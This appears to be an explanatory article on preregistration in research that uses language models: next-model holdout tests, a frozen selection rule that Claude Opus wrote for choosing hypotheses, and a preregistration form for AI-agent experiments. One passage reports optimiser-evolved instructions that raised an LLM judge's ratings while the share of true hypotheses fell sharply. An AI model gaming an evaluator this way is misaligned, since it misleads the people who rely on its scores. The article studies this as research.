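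A researcher may preregister only a hypothesis, such as "immigration weakens support for the welfare state". This stops them from changing the hypothesis later but leaves them free to choose how to test it. Miao and colleagues' agents all tested the same hypothesis and still reached opposing conclusions.

After a search ends, a researcher can freeze the winning program, prompt or threshold and preregister a test of it on data the search never used. This test needs no correction for the number of candidates the search tried. A good result supports that one procedure, but it doesn't show that another run of the search would find anything as good.

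To learn that, the researcher has to commit to the search before it starts. The registration would state what the candidates may contain, how many the search may try, which data it uses to score them, when it stops, how it picks the winner, and which final test the winner must pass. The researcher can specify all of this without knowing which candidate will win. Physicists who train filters on the signal region already work this way. Because a single run can succeed by chance, the registration should also fix the number of runs and commit the researcher to reporting all of them.

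### Testing on a language model that does not exist yet

Many researchers now use language models to label their data, for example to estimate how many texts in a collection were written by AI. They can try dozens of combinations of prompts and settings and keep the one that gives the answer they want. Registering that combination afterwards does little to correct the bias if the final test uses the same model and the same texts, because the model will probably label them much as it did before.

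*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* proposes running the final test on a later model:

1. Develop the prompt, settings and analysis on current models, with as many trials as necessary.
2. Preregister the exact procedure and a rule for which future models are eligible. In the team's own registration, these were general-purpose chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, excluding small and specialised versions.
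3. Wait until a company releases the first eligible model.
4. Run the registered procedure on that model and report the result.

A prompt can score high on one model because of how language models in general respond to it, because of a quirk of that model, or through luck. Tuning favours prompts that benefit from all three. On the next model, the old luck no longer helps, and neither does the old quirk unless the new model shares it. The new model therefore serves as a holdout, and a researcher without early access can't test prompts on it in advance. Requiring the researcher to use the first eligible model also stops them from trying several new models and reporting the most convenient one.

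### How often false results carried over

The team tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, language models had to say whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before AI chatbots were widely available. In the other, they read 100 pairs of food diaries and had to pick the day with fewer calories, which was the second day in half the pairs.

The team tried 11 configurations on 20 models from the four companies. Some used slanted prompts, such as one that described polished wording as possible evidence of AI. Others changed how random the model's answers were or gave the model ten items at once. A configuration counted as producing a false result if it pushed the answer past a fixed threshold. The team then checked whether the same configuration did the same on the next model released.

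| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Share labelled as AI-written | Share where the model picks the second day |
| True value | 0% | 50% |
| Threshold for a false result | 3% | 53% |
| False results found | 23 | 44 |
| Blocked on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| Carried over | 26% | 27% |
| Share of all valid tests that passed the threshold | 12% | 24% |

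The last row, calculated from the team's full results, shows roughly how often a configuration picked at random would pass. On the food diaries, configurations that had worked on one model passed on the next hardly more often than a random choice, so tuning gained almost nothing. On the peer reviews, they were about twice as likely to pass as a random choice, so some of the benefit of tuning carried over to the next model.

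The threshold for the food diaries was lenient. A coin tossed 100 times lands on heads at least 53 times 31% of the time, and significance at the 5% level requires 59 heads. Only two of the 44 false results reached that level. Most of the others were small enough to be due to chance, and many of them might have disappeared with fresh diaries even without a new model. The peer reviews include stronger cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled up to 13% of the reviews as AI-written when it received ten at a time, and the next model that gave valid answers did not show this effect.

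The team also applied the protocol to its own experiment. Seven configurations had produced false results on GPT-5.4, the last model released before the registration. On xAI's Grok 4.20, the first eligible model released after it, only one of the seven did. With so few cases, the protocol's true blocking rate could be anywhere from about 49% to 97%, and six of the seven configurations used the same food diaries.

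Using a newer model is also not enough unless the researcher commits to a configuration beforehand. On Grok 4.20, five configurations produced false results, including four that had not done so on GPT-5.4. A researcher who waited for the release and then searched could have reported any of the five.

Someone might try to beat the protocol by registering the configuration with the strongest false result on the current model, or the one that had worked most often so far. Testing on the next model still blocked at least 60% of these choices. The protocol did not noticeably hide real effects either. When the team resampled the food diaries to create a real difference, with fewer calories on the second day more often, the difference reappeared on the next model about as often as in a repeat test on the same model. A researcher who registered on a random day during the study would have waited 14.5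 days on average for the next model.

### What a new model does not fix

Successive models can share a bias. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled 3% of the reviews as AI-written when it received ten at a time, and Sonnet 4.6, the next model released, labelled 13%. If the team had registered only Anthropic's models, four of the eight false results on the peer reviews would have carried over to the company's next model, though the registration would at least have made the narrow choice of models visible. If every company's models mistake formal prose for AI writing, choosing different companies won't help, because preregistration prevents tuning but doesn't correct a biased measurement.

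The new model also labels the same 100 reviews. A prompt that happens to suit those reviews may keep working on them, so a stricter version of the protocol would use new data as well as a new model.

Most of the eligible models are closed, so outsiders can't inspect how their makers built them. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that such restrictions threaten the conclusions researchers draw from a model. For example, a researcher may not be able to check whether the new model saw the test items during training.

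A dishonest researcher could also register all 11 configurations separately and publish only one that worked. This would usually succeed, because at least one configuration produced a false result on 15 of the 18 models with valid answers about food diaries, and on 12 of 19 for the peer reviews. Registries offer some protection. AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicates, and the Open Science Framework (OSF) makes registrations public after an embargo, so readers can look for the unpublished studies.

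### A selection rule written by an optimiser

People wrote the prompts in that experiment. In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, Yang and Shi (2026) froze and preregistered a rule that a language model had written during an automated search.

The rule helps a model choose which scientific hypotheses to propose. To make hypotheses checkable, Yang and Shi used NAS-Bench-201, a table with the accuracy of 15,625 small neural networks on three sets of images. Each hypothesis is that changing one part of a network helps more, or less, when another part has a certain form. Of the 1,740 possible hypotheses, 198 are true.

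A good hypothesis should also be one that others would not have guessed. Yang and Shi had other language models rate every hypothesis, then converted the ratings into probabilities π that match how often such hypotheses are true. The score for one run is

R = Σ(T − π),

where T is 1 for a true hypothesis and 0 for a false one. If π is 30%, a true hypothesis adds 0.7 to the score and a false one subtracts 0.3.

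The optimiser, Claude Opus 5.5, proposed nine sets of instructions over three rounds, and the system tested each in six runs. Only one set was accepted. It told the model to draft 30 hypotheses, then keep the ten that it considered at least 55% likely but expected other models to put below 50%.

At that stage, the search used an earlier score, which counted true hypotheses that other models had doubted. The winner scored 1.67 in the search but 1.25 in fresh runs, below the 1.42 that plain generation (asking for ten hypotheses directly) scored at the start of the search. Yang and Shi later found a fault in this score and switched to R. When they rescored 19 earlier tests of various instructions, this set had the largest lead over plain generation, at 1.98 per run.

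A lead chosen as the largest of 19 and based on eight runs is likely to be partly luck. Yang and Shi therefore froze the instructions, registered the comparisons and pass marks, and made 24 new runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

| What the rule was compared with | Lead in R per run | Preregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Plain generation | 1.77 | yes |
| A newer batch of plain generation | 1.95 | yes |
| Drafting 30 and keeping the ten most likely to be true | 1.96 | yes |
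| Keeping a random ten of the same 30 | 1.55 | no |
| Keeping one uncommon type of hypothesis first | 0.95 | no |

The lead over plain generation shrank only from 1.98 to 1.77, and the share of true hypotheses rose from 79% to 83%. This is good evidence that the original lead was not just luck. However, all five comparisons use the same 24 runs of the rule, so they count as one confirmation rather than five.

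The comparison with random selection best isolates the rule's contribution, because both methods choose from the same drafts. Keeping the most likely hypotheses is a weak baseline, because true hypotheses that everyone expects get little credit under R, and this method did worse than a random choice from its own drafts. The type filter prioritized hypotheses about two parts of the network that are both in use. The rule beat this filter, which suggests that the rule does more than favour an undervalued type. But Yang and Shi added the random and type comparisons after seeing the data, so neither was a test fixed in advance.

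### What the frozen rule did not prove

The preregistered tests covered one model on one benchmark. When Yang and Shi applied the rule to hypotheses from GPT-6 Astra, it beat keeping the most likely ones by 1.08 on NAS-Bench-201 but trailed by 0.23 on HPOBench, a table of results for 30,000 combinations of neural-network settings.

The rule also doesn't seem to work the way its wording suggests. When asked separately, Sonnet gave a probability of at least 55% to only 27% of the hypotheses it had kept, compared with 45% of those it had discarded. A preregistered test can show that an evolved procedure works without showing why, which makes it harder to predict where else it will work.

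The gain also depends on a few recurring hypotheses. Avoiding one false hypothesis, which had a 97% probability based on the other models' ratings, contributed most. That hypothesis missed the required effect size by 0.07 percentage points on one of the three image sets. Without the ten most influential hypotheses, the lead over plain generation falls to 0.07, although removing the most favourable cases is bound to shrink it. If the hypotheses are treated as a random sample, like the runs, the 90% interval for the lead widens from 1.30–2.25 to 0.38–3.30. The wider interval includes zero if R is calculated from Sonnet's own ratings instead of the other models'.

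The tests also did not show that the optimiser reliably finds good rules. An earlier run with the same score had ended with plain generation, partly because a filter meant to block technical terms had rejected the word "conventional". Yang and Shi would have to preregister the search and repeat it many times to measure how often it succeeds.

### A flawed score that passed its tests

The fault in the earlier score shows a limit of preregistration. Yang and Shi had asked the rating models only for the probability that a change would help more under some condition, then subtracted it from 100% to get the probability that it would help less. This ignores the chance that the condition makes no difference. If a model gives 20% to "more", 10% to "less" and 70% to "no difference", the subtraction puts "less" at 80%, so a true hypothesis that the change helps less looks widely expected when it wasn't.

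More than half of the true hypotheses were of the "less" kind, and none of these could count as surprising. Yang and Shi were also testing whether models do better after seeing the results of 100 small experiments. In three preregistered stages, the earlier score showed gains for Claude models. Opus's score on NAS-Bench-201 rose from 1.08 to 2.12, almost entirely because it proposed more hypotheses of the "more" kind, the only kind the score could reward. When Yang and Shi asked for all three probabilities and rescored the runs, none of the gains held up.

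New runs could not expose the fault because they used the same score. An outside audit led to its discovery. Yang and Shi recommend registering checks of the score itself, such as whether it can reward every kind of true hypothesis, and requiring the score to pass before any confirmatory test. Similarly, BaBar's physicists could not unblind an analysis until it had satisfied reviewers.

Preregistration worked better in another part of the study, in which the optimiser had evolved instructions to raise the ratings given by a language model judge. Yang and Shi predicted that these ratings would rise while the share of true hypotheses fell by at least 20 percentage points. Both predictions were correct in every case they tested. For Opus on NAS-Bench-201, the share of true hypotheses fell from 87% to 28%.

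### What to fix in an experiment on AI agents

Researchers in these studies could check the models' answers against known facts. Many experiments have no known answers to check against because they study how AI agents behave, such as how they negotiate or whether they share human biases. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists the choices that a researcher could adjust until the expected behaviour appears. The table shows some of them.

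| Part of the experiment | Choices to fix in advance |
|---|---|
| Agent | Company, model version, randomness settings, limits on tokens or turns |
| Environment | Memory, tools, number of agents and their roles |
| Prompt | Wording, examples, order of instructions, amount of context |
| Design | Tasks, test items, number of answers per condition |
| Answers | How to read them, when to retry, what to do with refusals |
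| Analysis | Outcome measure, statistical test, exclusions, averaging |
| Reporting | Which models, prompts and pilot studies to mention |

Vaccaro shows how much such choices matter with an experiment on anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it. The experiment had 2,430 versions, which combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances to the anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers. On the index used to measure anchoring, 0 means that the anchor had no effect, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from below 0, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could pick three models that all show humanlike anchoring and present them as a robustness check.

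Researchers who use Vaccaro's registration form must give exact model versions, complete prompts and the rules for excluding answers. They must also say how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, and whether those results influenced the hypothesis. They can still change the design if they set the rules for changing it in advance. For example, a researcher could register that they will add 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20%, and use harder questions if it is above 90%.

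### Secret pilots

The economist John Horton and colleagues have argued that preregistration makes little sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because expense no longer limits how many versions a researcher can try. At a dollar and 30 seconds each, running all 2,430 versions of the anchoring experiment one after another would cost $2,430 and take about 20 hours.

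The same low prices let a researcher run everything in secret, register the version that worked, and then rerun it as the official test. A small pilot with human subjects leaves real doubt about what new participants will do, but a secret pilot with a language model can use the same model, prompt and questions as the official experiment, so the outcome is nearly certain before registration. Vaccaro's form asks researchers to disclose pilots and confirm that data collection has not begun, which makes lying riskier but can't prevent it.

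The next-model protocol is a stronger defence against secret pilots because nobody outside the company can run one on an unreleased model. It suits questions about language models in general, but not about how one particular model behaves. For questions of the second kind, researchers can check session logs for earlier pilots. Yang and Shi searched their Claude models' logs for experiments on the two benchmarks that predated their first registration and found none. But the times on their 16 registration documents come from their own computer, and they acknowledge that these don't prove when the documents were written. This matters because the series took about three days from first registration to last. Depositing each document with a public registry before the runs would have provided independent proof.

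### Does preregistration discourage exploration?

Researchers have discovered some important behaviours of AI models by accident, and a strict plan might discourage them from following up on surprises. Vaccaro replies that researchers may explore freely if they label the results as exploratory and retest the important ones.

Yang and Shi's study supports this reply. They noticed the optimiser's rule only after changing the score and re-examining old runs, which their original plan did not include. They then tested the finding properly on new runs, which were easy to produce. Where new data are scarce, as with market prices, confirming an unexpected finding may take years.

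### Choosing the design for its likely result

In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, Maziarz raises an objection that applies even if every researcher honestly follows a complete plan. Journals reward results that differ from earlier ones, and small changes in design or analysis often change the result. Researchers therefore have a reason to register a design likely to produce a new result, a practice Maziarz calls "pre-hacking".

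A company can design a preregistered trial to favour its drug without running a secret pilot. If it knows which patients respond best, it can register a trial that enrols only them. It can also compare the drug with a sugar pill when a placebo that imitates the drug's side effects would produce a stronger response in the control group and so a smaller measured benefit. Each trial's P-value can be correct for its own design, but the field as a whole has tried many designs and may publish mainly the striking results.

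Agents could make this easier, since one laboratory could use them to draw up and run 20 registered designs in an afternoon. A public registry would let readers count the designs, but Maziarz argues that a count isn't enough, because the designs' results differ by more than sampling error.

A partial answer, included in Vaccaro's form, is to register the whole range of versions. A researcher lists all the models, prompts and settings in advance, along with a rule for combining the results, and reports every result. For anchoring, that would mean publishing all 2,430 results instead of three convenient ones. Maziarz also recommends this kind of analysis, and concentrating on effects large enough to survive changes in design. The researcher could still leave out the versions most likely to give an unwelcome result, but critics can see the list and run what is missing.
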